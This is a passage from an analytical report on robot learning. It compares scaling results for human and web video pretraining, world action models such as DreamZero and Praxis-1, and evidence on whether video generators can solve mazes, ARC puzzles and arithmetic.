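where H is the number of hours. For new backgrounds b is 15.88, so ten times more hours should add about 16 percentage points. The policy that succeeded 58% of the time after 10,000 hours should reach 74% after 100,000, which would cut its failures by more than a third. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 90%, and one more to 106%. Since that is impossible, the line has to bend somewhere before 10 million hours.

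A second version of the policy, which generates future video before acting, started higher and climbed more slowly. With new backgrounds, it went from 49% at 100 hours to 73% at 50,000, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. Extending a straight line through its results at 100 and 5,000 hours gives 70% at 50,000, slightly below the actual result, so there was no sign of levelling off in that range. If the trend continues, 500,000 hours would give about 82%. The team kept roughly half of the footage it started with, so that would require about a million hours of raw video.

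The curve reflects more than the effect of data, because larger collections were also trained with larger batches, up to 16 times the size. The team increased the batch size because small batches stopped helping early. For each test, the team reported the best score among several saved versions of the policy, which probably raises all the scores a little.

For real robots, the same paper compares results with and without human video but doesn't give a curve. With a changed tablecloth and lighting, human video raised average success on four tasks from 2.5% to 67.5%. In a separate experiment without post-training, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success across 20 tasks from 20% to 30.5%.

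*JoyAI-RA 0.5* measured a real robot's performance after training on several amounts of video, but didn't fit a scaling law to the results. The score is the average share of subtasks that the robot completed, and "unseen" tests involved new objects, positions, backgrounds or lighting, not new kinds of task. In the first experiment, increasing the video from about 2,000 to over 20,000 hours raised the unseen score from 37.6 to 60.2. The second experiment varied only the video used to train the world model, and going from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours raised the unseen score from 56.9 to 72.4. The score had already reached 67.7 with 25% of that data, and its gain per tenfold increase in video was less than a third as large after that point as before it, though the paper reports no sign of a plateau.

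Dyna Robotics, a start-up, tested the widest range of dataset sizes, pretraining a WAM on up to a million hours of human video. The company calls the result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 tasks after post-training rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

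Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases makes the studies easier to compare. *EgoStudy* measures gains in tasks finished in simulated kitchens.

| Study | Test | Hours of human video | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoStudy* | Simulated kitchens | 18 to 1,850 | 3 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, first version | Simulation, new backgrounds | 100 to 10,000 | 16 points |
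| *Open-HumanWAM*, second version | Simulation, new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 | 9 points |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, first experiment | Real robot, unseen conditions | 2,000 to 20,000 | 23 points |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, second experiment | Real robot, unseen conditions | 5,300 to 53,000 | 16 points |
| Dyna Robotics | 14 tasks after post-training | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 11 points |

Every result is a gain, which is good evidence that human video helps. The *EgoStudy* figure is the least certain, because each score comes from only 240 trials and a difference of five or six points could be chance. The other gains differ partly because the tests differ in difficulty, and a robot that already succeeds most of the time has less room to improve. A team can therefore hope to extrapolate its own curve a moderate distance, but has little basis for predicting the slope on a different robot or set of tasks.

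Performance on individual skills is harder to forecast than average performance. Dyna's robot could not turn the key of a lockbox at all with any of the three smaller amounts of video tested, the largest being 100,000 hours, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. RoboJEPA's ability to get around an obstacle also appeared abruptly.

### What the leading systems can do

The best commercial results are much higher than those curves suggest. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported that GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, averaged a 99% success rate on a set of simple physical tasks, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a policy without pretraining. GEN-1 also folded 200 boxes in a row without human help. Training for each task used about an hour of robot data, on top of the company's half a million hours of human recordings.

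The step from 64% to 99% is not a scaling curve, because more than the amount of data changed. The collection had not quite doubled since GEN-0, and even at the steepest slope in the table, that increase would add only about 6 points. Generalist AI had also used more compute, improved its pretraining, and added reinforcement learning and human guidance. Some of these changes probably mattered more than the extra hours. The company says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

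Physical Intelligence, the start-up behind π0.5, puts more emphasis on new combinations of skills. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that follows new instructions and can use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. According to The Decoder, the model folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data, matching experienced teleoperators trying the task on that robot for the first time. The model had been trained on folding data from other robots, so it was transferring a known skill to a new robot. By October the company was letting customers adapt its latest models with their own data, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

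Learning a task from a single example is still less reliable. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that copies a short task after one demonstration, without further training. The model's average success rate across ten tasks was 59%, according to IoT Tech News.

These results are evidence of how far robots have come, and they make the weak claim about embodied skill much more credible. They are less useful for forecasting because each describes a finished system that differed from earlier ones in many ways.

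### Variety against sheer hours

*Open-HumanWAM* drew two series of datasets from one source to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. In the first series, variety grew with the hours, and the 100-hour dataset covered 62 tasks in 222 places. In the second, every dataset covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 places, so the 100-hour dataset averaged under three minutes per task. Both series ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset.

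With new backgrounds, the curve was steeper by 4.7 points per tenfold increase in hours when variety grew too than when only hours grew. The team concludes that developers should expand both. Because the two curves end at roughly the same point, the steeper one must start about eight points lower, at 100 hours. With a small, fixed number of hours, it therefore seems better to film thousands of tasks briefly than sixty at length.

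This probably also explains why robot data did so poorly on new tasks in *HumanScale*. Teleoperated robots mostly work at fixed stations on scripted tasks, so more hours add little new information. Yuan and colleagues found that wrist-position error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high after pretraining on a single egocentric dataset as after pretraining on a mixture of datasets of similar total size. They caution, however, that the effect of the robot training also differed.

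Generalist AI likewise says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is modest. It compared models pretrained on eight datasets, some built around specific tasks and others in which people could do anything, and their prediction errors differed by less than 5%.

Careful processing can also substitute for more hours of video. Datasets describe hand positions using different axes and points of reference. *Open-HumanWAM* converted 1,000 hours from four sources to one convention, which raised success with new backgrounds from 43% to 52%. According to the paper's first fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by adding data would take nearly four times as much video. A forecast based only on hours would miss such gains.

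### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, doubts that video of human hands will ever be enough to teach robots dexterity. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which video does not capture. Engineers have spent decades learning how to record images and speech, but they have no comparable experience recording touch.

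To lift a glass between two fingers, a person has to press with each finger with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the weight of the glass and μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and glass. For a 300-gram glass and μ = 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. Grips of 3 and 30 newtons look much the same on video because glass doesn't visibly bend.

Converting hand motion to gripper commands also loses how hard the person squeezed. When someone holds a glass 7 centimetres wide, their fingertips are 7 centimetres apart however firm the grip, and a gripper that closes to 7 centimetres only touches the glass. A teleoperator commands the gripper to close further than the glass allows, so the recorded command contains some information about force. This may be one reason policies pretrained on human video still benefit from some robot data.

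Yuan and colleagues found that more video improved wrist position but not the fine finger movements in which touch matters most. This fits Brooks's argument, but they offer other explanations. Hand-tracking software makes errors that can obscure small finger movements, and a robot's fingers may need to adjust differently from a person's to keep hold of the same object. Better tracking would help with the tracking errors even without touch data.

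The best reply to Brooks is that robots trained mostly on recordings of people now do some delicate work reliably. Turning a key and packing phones into cases, which GEN-1 does in 15.5 seconds per phone, both involve plenty of contact. Generalist AI points out that people wearing its recording devices move more fluidly than teleoperators. The wearers' sense of touch shapes their movements even if the recording doesn't include force measurements.

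This is enough to reject the idea that useful dexterity has to wait for large collections of touch data, but it doesn't show that video alone can produce the dexterity of a human hand. GEN-1 also learned from robot data and from experience, which can teach a policy the effects of force by trial and error. Its most reliable results are for tasks it repeated hundreds of times. On RoboDojo, a simulated test whose 42 tasks are more varied, the *Open-HumanWAM* policy pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded 14% of the time overall and 20.5% on tasks requiring precision. Some researchers have begun to include touch directly. Being-H0.8, which the same paper describes, extends egocentric pretraining to predict tactile sensor readings as well as what a camera will see.

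## Does ordinary web video make robots more capable?

Egocentric video is cheaper to collect than teleoperation data, but someone still has to wear a camera while doing chores. Ordinary web video doesn't require that effort, but it lacks motor commands and rarely shows a robot, so a policy can't simply copy it. Developers therefore first train a model to predict web video, then use a much smaller amount of robot data to teach it to turn its predictions into movement. Robots trained this way have beaten strong rivals in several tests, although few of those tests isolate what the web video contributed.

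### Predicting the video, then finding the actions

The recipe follows from a basic rule of probability. Let c be what the robot knows at a given moment (recent camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction), v the next second or so of video, and a the robot's actions during that time. Then

p(v, a | c) = p(v | c) × p(a | v, c)

The first factor describes how the scene will probably change as the task proceeds. It doesn't involve actions, so a model can learn much of it from any video of people doing things. The second describes which motor commands would produce a given video. A network that estimates this second factor is called an inverse dynamics model, and it needs training data from the robot itself.

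Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf. The video model predicts frames in which the gripper closes around the cup and lifts it. The inverse dynamics model compares those frames and calculates the movement between them, which is to close the gripper and then raise it four centimetres. Calculating the movement is a much narrower problem than predicting the frames, because a rise of four centimetres looks similar whether the gripper holds a cup or a book. This is the main reason to hope that a little robot data will be enough to train the inverse dynamics model.

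Rhoda AI, a start-up that has raised $450 million according to The Robot Report, uses one network to predict video and another to work out the robot's actions. Its post *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* describes a loop that runs several times a second. The video model predicts a short stretch of future video, the inverse dynamics model converts the prediction into actions, and the robot's cameras supply new images for the next round. Other developers train a single network to predict video and actions together.

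The narrower problem still requires data on a wide range of actions. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted a video model to four new simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a frying pan on a stove, without retraining the inverse dynamics model. The robot completed 21.5% of trials when the inverse dynamics model had been trained only on successful demonstrations, and 84% when the training data also included the results of other actions from the same starting points. Demonstrations contain only the actions a skilled person would choose, so they provide little information about the effects of other actions.

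The additional recordings don't have to show successful attempts, so a real robot might be able to collect them without a teleoperator. But the team collected them by repeatedly resetting a simulator to a saved state, which is impossible in a real kitchen.

### DreamZero and its rivals

NVIDIA's DreamZero, the WAM described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, has some of the best published results on real robots. NVIDIA started with Wan 2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web-scale video. It then trained the model on about 500 hours of teleoperation of the AgiBot G1, a two-armed wheeled robot, recorded in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets.

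For comparison, the team trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same 500 hours. One version of each started from a model pretrained on images and text, with no earlier robot training. The other had already trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots. All the tests used unfamiliar places and objects. A second set of tests used a Franka arm and the DROID data. The scores below are the average share of each task that the robot completed.

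| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0 |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | below 1% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% | not included |

The new tasks for the AgiBot included ironing and untying shoelaces, so DreamZero was doing more than repeating familiar movements with different objects. But complete success was much rarer than partial progress. In 40 trials of new tasks on the Franka arm, DreamZero completed the task in nine, GR00T in five and π0.5 in three.

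The comparison in the last column is the most relevant to web video. Both kinds of model were pretrained on web data and then trained on the same robot recordings, but the VLAs learned almost nothing useful from those recordings. This suggests that models learn something about movement from video that they don't learn from captioned pictures.

However, DreamZero differed from the VLAs in other ways. It had to predict video as well as actions during the robot training, which gave it much more information to learn from in each of the 500 hours. It is also a very large model, and although the team matched the number of training steps and the examples per step, a larger network does more computation in each step. Isolating the effect of web video would require comparing DreamZero with the same network started from random parameters.

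The paper offers evidence that the quality of the predicted video matters. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad prediction, which the robot then carried out accurately. A 14-billion-parameter video model also produced better predictions and better actions than a 5-billion-parameter one. In a separate experiment, adding 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of another robot, without action labels, led to a relative improvement of more than 42% on new tasks. Those clips were demonstrations recorded for the purpose, so they are closer to egocentric data than to ordinary web video.

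Drift and speed are two practical objections to controlling robots with video generators, but both turned out to be manageable. Drift makes generated worlds incoherent after a minute or so. DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real camera images after each burst of movement, so errors in the generated video don't build up. A simple implementation needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, but engineering improvements cut the planning time to 0.15 seconds.

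University researchers have reported similar advantages. *Large Video Planner*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, generates a video of how to do a task, which a robot then follows. It consistently outperformed leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks in its developers' tests.

The advantage of web video may shrink as robot data accumulate. According to *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, Physical Intelligence bet for a time that world models would generalise to new tasks far better than VLAs. World models did at first, but the company's own VLA caught up as more data came in. This account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, web video would help a team with 500 hours of robot data more than one with 500,000.

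### Rhoda's bet on web video

Sources differ on how much web video Rhoda uses. The investor newsletter put it at hundreds of millions of hours, while the page for RoboPapers' *Ep#79*, a podcast episode with the company's researchers, gives "hundreds of years", or a few million hours. The same page reports that Rhoda can adapt its model to a new task with as little as 20 hours of robot data.

Rhoda's robots follow the video that the model predicts, so the approach depends on better predictions making the robots more capable. A developer could test this by measuring how often a robot completes the same task with several saved versions of a video model that differ in size and training compute.

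If the versions that predicted video better also succeeded more often, and the relationship held across many tasks, engineers could use it to forecast how robots' success rates will improve with compute. They can measure video prediction on thousands of clips without running a robot, and they know fairly well how it improves with compute. DreamZero's failures suggest that such a relationship exists, since a robot that follows a predicted video can only be as good as the prediction.

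But even a clear result would be weak evidence about the value of more web video, because a larger model can predict better, and control a robot better, with the same footage. Comparing a handful of versions couldn't separate the effects of model size, compute and data if these changed together. And results on one task wouldn't show how steep the relationship is for another.

### Runway's Praxis-1

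In November, Runway, a company known for its video generators, released Praxis-1, a WAM with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download and adapt. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a 46.2% success rate on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. The next best model in the company's comparison, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, followed by NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano with 36.8% and π0.5 with 28.0%.

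With 1,200 trials for each model, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about two percentage points. Praxis-1's lead over π0.5 is therefore secure, but its lead over FLUX 3 Action could be partly luck. FLUX 3 Action is also much smaller. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes it as a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining strongly emphasized video. Models from two companies outside robotics now beat a leading VLA, which is a good sign for video pretraining, but the evidence would be stronger if the models had seen the same robot data.

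Runway also adapted Praxis-1 to a Google robot that was absent from its training data. In simulation, the model succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for RT-1, the policy Google built for that robot. RT-1 dates from 2022, so it is a rather weak baseline. The evidence from real hardware is thinner. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a trial by Noble Machines, a Runway partner, whose humanoid robot cleared an untidy pile of planks in six of ten attempts after 30 minutes of examples.

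The most informative experiment is a small one in Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026). The company pretrained policies from scratch on either web video or video of teleoperated robots, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target they placed an object. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, the average error was 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for robot video, well within the margin of error. An hour of web video, which costs almost nothing, seemed to be as useful as an hour of robot video.

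Another possible explanation is that neither source taught the policies very much. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, puts the error on the company's graph at about 18 centimetres with 10 hours of video and about 16 with 1,000, a fall of roughly one centimetre for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, halving the error to 8 centimetres would take another eight tenfold increases, for a total of 100 billion hours, about 36 times as much video as Epoch AI estimated for the whole internet.

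Praxis-1 presumably learned from far more video than these test policies and may improve faster, so the line isn't a forecast of its performance. But the line gives little support to Runway's conclusion that the bottleneck is now how much general video a model can train on. An error of 16 centimetres is also large enough to miss a coaster completely.

Other work does support the narrower claim that video of people can replace video of robots. *Future Optical Flow Prediction Improves Robot Control & Video Generation* (2026) pretrained a model for the same number of steps on either short clips of people handling objects or all of DROID, and the human clips gave better results. *HumanScale* reached a similar conclusion with egocentric video, and variety is again the likely reason.

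### Learning to navigate from general video

Navigation provides a cleaner test of general video. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University trained models from scratch. In the navigation tests, a model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. To plan a route, the software searched for eight movements whose predicted final view looked most like a picture of the destination, using the cross-entropy method, as JEPA planners do. The team then measured how far the planned route was from the recorded one.

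The baseline had trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling this to 100 billion reduced the planning error moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video instead reduced the error more, with the same total amount of training. In a second experiment, the team fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance levelled off once navigation data made up about 1% of the total, or 2 billion tokens.

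This is strong evidence that, for this task, most of what a model needs can come from data unrelated to the robot. It is also better controlled than the commercial results, because the model and the number of tokens stayed the same. But captioned images and plain text also helped, though less than video, so some of the gain may come from varied data of any kind. Public navigation recordings are also scarce, so the second 50 billion tokens of them were probably repeats of the first, which would make doubling them a weak baseline.

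The result may also not carry over to handling objects. Plenty of web video shows how the view changes when a camera moves forward or turns left, because people film while they walk, but much less of it shows how firmly to hold a glass. The team also checked the planned routes against recorded ones without having a robot follow the plans, so the experiment leaves out the small errors that build up when a robot acts.

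### What a controlled test would need

Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute write that researchers still poorly understand how different kinds of additional training data affect robot policies. A good test of web video would keep the network design, its size, the robot demonstrations and the procedure for learning actions the same, and vary only the pretraining. One copy of the network would start from random parameters, and others would pretrain with equal compute on web video, robot video, or images and text. Researchers would repeat this with several amounts of web video, then count how many tasks each copy completes on real robots, using tasks and places that the demonstrations did not cover.

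Several teams have run parts of this test. In *TAPESTRY* (2026), a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 13% of trials, while a version that predicts video and actions jointly reached 78%. But how the policy trained on robot data mattered at least as much as its starting point. When the team dropped video prediction from that training, the success rate fell to zero. Some of the gains that developers attribute to web video may therefore come from predicting video during robot training, which doesn't require web video.

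The benefit of pretraining on video can also look very different depending on how long the policies have trained. *Surgical WAM* (2026) trained two versions of a policy on the same demonstrations, after first training one of them on video without action labels. The pretrained version peaked at 86% success after 80,000 training steps, while the other took 160,000 steps to peak at 79%. Stopping both versions early would have shown an advantage much larger than seven points.

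Yu and colleagues tested whether general video is enough. With the later training held fixed, a policy built on an unmodified Wan model completed 68.4% of a set of long simulated tasks. A policy built on the same model after further training on more than 10,000 hours of video of robots and people handling objects completed 97.8%. The further training also made the model predict strictly forward in time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new footage. Even so, a generator trained on general video seems to have a lot to learn from more relevant video. π0.5, which is not built on a video generator, scores 92.4% on the same tasks, so web video is not the only way to do well on them.

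*XPACE* (2026) comes closest to a scaling experiment. It further trained a pretrained video generator on a collection of video, saving versions after none, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of it, and then gave each version the same training on actions. The full collection reduced the benchmark error by 12.5% and the first eighth alone reduced it by 8.1%, so returns diminished quickly, at least for this collection. The paper notes that the later versions had used more compute as well as more data.

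Nobody appears to have run a complete test, which would vary the amount of ordinary web video, hold model size and compute fixed, and measure performance on a wide range of tasks on real robots. It would be expensive because each version of the model needs hundreds of supervised trials, but companies that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the premise that web video works could afford it. Until someone runs this test, forecasters can reasonably assume that web video reduces the robot data needed for a new task, but they have no reliable estimate of how much each additional million hours helps.

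## Can models trained on video solve abstract problems?

Language models learned only to predict text, yet people now use them for translation, programming and mathematics by describing the task. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that video generators are on a similar path and may be close to a "GPT-3 moment for vision". GPT-3 was the 2020 language model that could attempt many tasks without further training. Their main claim is that one video model will replace the separate vision programs that now find edges, outline objects or edit pictures. They also report early signs of reasoning, which would support the strong claim if the reasoning extended to problems that have little to do with the physical world.

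### Solving a puzzle by animating it

The experimenters give the model a picture and an instruction. The picture might show a maze with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal, and the instruction might be to slide the red circle along the white path. The model then generates an eight-second video with the picture as its first frame. The video solves the maze if the red circle reaches the green one without crossing a wall. Wiedemer and colleagues call this chain-of-frames, by analogy with chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.

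The Google DeepMind team generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They tried Veo 3 on 62 tasks, 12 times each, and measured both models more carefully on seven tasks. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year before Veo 3. Veo 3 was also much better at completing a pattern so that its two halves mirror each other.

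Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference to these scores. If every maze were equally hard and each video had a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − p)^10

This is 78% when p is about 14%, so about six in seven individual videos could fail. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On random patterns in the symmetry task, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst.

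Veo 3 did worse on more abstract tasks. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one video out of 12, and it extended a rule from example grids equally rarely. In visual analogies (A is to B as C is to what?), it could copy a change of colour or size, but when the change was a reflection or a rotation, it scored below the one in three expected from guessing. More attempts are a poor way to fix such a consistent mistake. *CollabVR* (2026) makes the same point about skipped sub-goals and wrong solution paths, so it uses a vision-language model to check each clip and correct the next prompt.

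### Learning from a few examples

In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared video and language models more directly, using CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion. They froze both networks and trained small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, on the same puzzles. The video model received each example as a clip that showed the puzzle and then switched to the solution. The language model received the same grids as text.

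In the ARC-AGI test, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% of the puzzles and the language model solved 8%. On ConceptARC, a related test organised by concepts such as "inside" and "count", CogVideoX1.5 scored 33% and Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, scored 41%. Three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 18% and 24%. But LTX, a video generator with 13 billion parameters, scored 24%, so training on video does not guarantee an advantage.

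On other tasks the team varied the number of training examples. The table includes the video model's best and worst kinds of problem.

| Task | Training examples | CogVideoX1.5 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 21 × 21 | 100 | 94% | 0.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 1,000 | 79% | 14% |
| Game of Life | 30 | 96% | 63% |
| Langton's ant, ten steps ahead | 1,000 | 98% | 47% |
| One-dimensional automaton, rule 150 | 50 | 1% | 97% |
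| Chess, checkmate in one move | 1,000 | 22% | 56% |

The Game of Life, Langton's ant and rule 150 are cellular automata, in which simple rules determine how the cells of a grid change. The video model did best when the grid was two-dimensional. A cell touches the one below it in a picture, but the two are a whole row apart when the grid is written as text. The models were roughly even across 16 one-dimensional automata, which fit on a line of text, and rule 150 is an extreme case among these. The team suggests that the language model did better at chess because its training text contained so much chess.

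This is good evidence that pretraining on video teaches a network something it can reuse, since 100 examples would not normally be enough to learn to solve mazes. But it shows an advantage on problems with a spatial layout more than in reasoning. The language model also had to output its answer immediately, without the intermediate steps that such models use for hard problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that writes out such steps, scored 21% on ARC-AGI with a single attempt, compared with 12.5% for the video model.

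### A million puzzles and a plateau

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tests whether video models need more training on puzzles. More than 50 researchers and engineers wrote programs that generate 150 kinds of puzzle, and used 100 of those kinds to make a million training clips. The test covers 50 of the kinds used in training and the 50 that were not.

People scored 0.974 out of 1 on this test. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.546, Veo 3.1 scored 0.480 and the open model Wan2.2 scored 0.371. The team then trained adapters for Wan2.2 on increasing numbers of clips.

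| Training clips | Familiar kinds of puzzle | New kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The improvement on new kinds of puzzle is encouraging because the model cannot have memorised them. But performance stopped improving at 200,000 clips, still far below the human level. The paper attributes the plateau to the design of current video generators. The experiment's design could also be responsible, since every clip came from the same 100 kinds of puzzle and the small adapters may have run out of capacity. More varied training data does seem to help. *OpenCoF* (2026) improved Wan2.2 on four outside tests with only 17,000 reasoning videos from four sources.

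The scores also include partial credit. In one task, a dot must fetch a key and take it to the matching door, and a video can earn 65% of the marks even if the dot never reaches the door. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted a puzzle as solved only if the video reached the goal through legal moves, though they allowed minor errors in models they had not trained. On six kinds of multi-step puzzle from the same suite, the Wan2.2 model that had scored 0.685 overall solved 11.3%.

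### Where the solving happens

The name "chain-of-frames" suggests that a generator works out the solution one frame at a time. But many video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, looked for the solution in the denoising steps instead. At each one, they converted the network's current estimate of the finished video into pictures. The estimate is

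x_τ + (1 − τ) × f

where x_τ is the partly denoised video, τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished video, and f is the network's predicted direction from noise to video.

In a maze, the early estimates showed several routes at once, and all but one faded over the following steps. The team found several overlapping candidate solutions in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected, and named the process chain-of-steps. They also found that most of the problem-solving within each step happened in the network's middle layers.

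Some of this overlap is expected, because a diffusion model's early predictions are averages of possible outcomes. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are coherent solutions rather than a blur, and that they are more common in the version of Wan2.2 trained on puzzles. Averaging also does not explain why the later steps often settle on the correct route.

The second piece of evidence is weaker. Replacing the whole video with noise at a single step cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less harm. But the network can repair a single frame using the intact frames around it, whereas replacing the whole video destroys every frame at once.

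*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a problem has only one possible outcome, extra denoising steps add no serial computation, meaning operations that must happen one after another, beyond what the network itself can do. So even if a video model solves problems during denoising, adding steps does not give it more reasoning on problems of this kind, whereas a language model can solve harder problems by writing a longer chain-of-thought. In the paper's experiments with colliding balls, predictions got worse as the chain of collisions grew longer, even with more denoising steps. Most of this decline disappeared in videos of the same length with a single ball.

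Zhang and colleagues make the frames work as successive steps in a solution, as the term "chain-of-frames" implies. Their 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 generates these steps in order, one frame or short segment at a time, and marks the end with a red border. Training concentrates on high noise levels, where the next move is hidden and the network has to infer it. The team then finds the moves where the model's attempts go wrong and trains it on successful alternatives that it generated itself.

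Together these changes raised average success on four sets of puzzles and robot-planning tasks from 23.3% to 83.8%. Without special training, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 solved between 0% and 20% of each set and Veo 3.1 solved at most 5%, although the team tested each on only 20 to 30 problems per set. The new model also solved some puzzles larger than those it trained on. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, it trained with up to three boxes and solved 74% of puzzles with four and 54% with five.

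Little of this ability seems to come from pretraining on ordinary video. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with only 132 million parameters from scratch on the game alone, and it solved 79.6% of the standard Sokoban puzzles. The pretrained model, which was almost 40 times larger, solved 90.8%. They also trained a separate model for each benchmark, whereas the appeal of a language model is that one model can do many different tasks.

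### The prompt-rewriter objection

Many video services use a language model to rewrite a user's prompt in more detail. That language model might solve the problem itself, so that the video generator only has to draw the answer. Wiedemer and colleagues accept that this probably happened when Veo 3 completed simple Sudokus. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the problems from the picture alone.

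The objection is very strong for written problems. Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking with Video* that Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 98.9% of questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But of the 115 correct answers they examined from their written tests, only about 14% had fully correct working in the video. They could not switch off Sora 2's rewriter, so they tested Wan 2.5, whose rewriter can be switched off. Judged from the last frame, Wan 2.5 scored 78.4% on GSM8K with the rewriter and 0% without it.

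*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by printing questions on a card and asking the models to write the answers in an empty box. The video generator MiniMax-H3 got 1.4% right by itself and 98.3% when a rewriter rewrote the prompt first. The rewritten prompt included the answer, and when the team deleted only that, the score fell to zero.

An image generator can fail to write a correct answer even when its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, carries information about that answer. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the encoder's output ranked the first token of the correct answer among its top ten for 140 of 150 factual questions, but the generator wrote none of those answers.

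Most generators also failed to copy a word printed in the question, so they may have failed the card test because they didn't understand what to do with the card. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because after Chu and colleagues trained four image generators on the tasks, the generators copied words correctly 80% to 93% of the time but still answered only 0% to 2% of the arithmetic and factual questions correctly.

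Video generators can solve some spatial problems by themselves. In the work with the best results on drawn puzzles, Acuaviva and colleagues gave their video model the same neutral text for every puzzle, so neither a prompt rewriter nor the text encoder had any information about the problem. The generators' apparent skill at written problems, however, comes mostly from a language model.

### Reasoning in pixels without learning from footage

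Arithmetic can also be drawn, so this limit might come from how developers train generators rather than from pictures themselves. Chu and colleagues tested this by training new networks with no text input. The question, the working and the answer were all images. These networks learned to solve arithmetic, word problems and puzzles that mix text with shapes.

The models' error at each step also fell predictably with size, from 0.174 for a model with 7.6 million parameters to 0.037 for one with 458 million. A power law fitted to models with up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error to within 2%. Intermediate steps helped, as they do in language models. On a task that combines calculation with painting, a model that drew the steps frame by frame solved 98.1% of problems, while one that answered in a single frame solved 29.2%.

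These experiments show that a network can reason about symbols in pixels. But the networks learned from computer-generated problems with worked solutions, so the results don't support the strong claim that a network can learn to reason from footage of the world.

Solving abstract problems with video can also take far more compute than solving them with symbols. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video generators to show a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube during nine specified turns, with only three faces visible. Their best billion-parameter model showed the right colours after 83.7% of turns and took about 2.7 × 10^20 operations to train. A network with 2.8 million parameters that represented the stickers as symbols was right 99.9% of the time after 20 turns. Training it took roughly 1/8,000 as much compute, not counting the language encoder that both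 systems borrowed.

The video models' loss did not predict which was better at the task. Loss fell roughly along a power law, as it does for text. But after 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model got the colours right after only 3.7% of turns, while a 70-million-parameter model with a higher loss got them right after 41%.

### Video models beside language models

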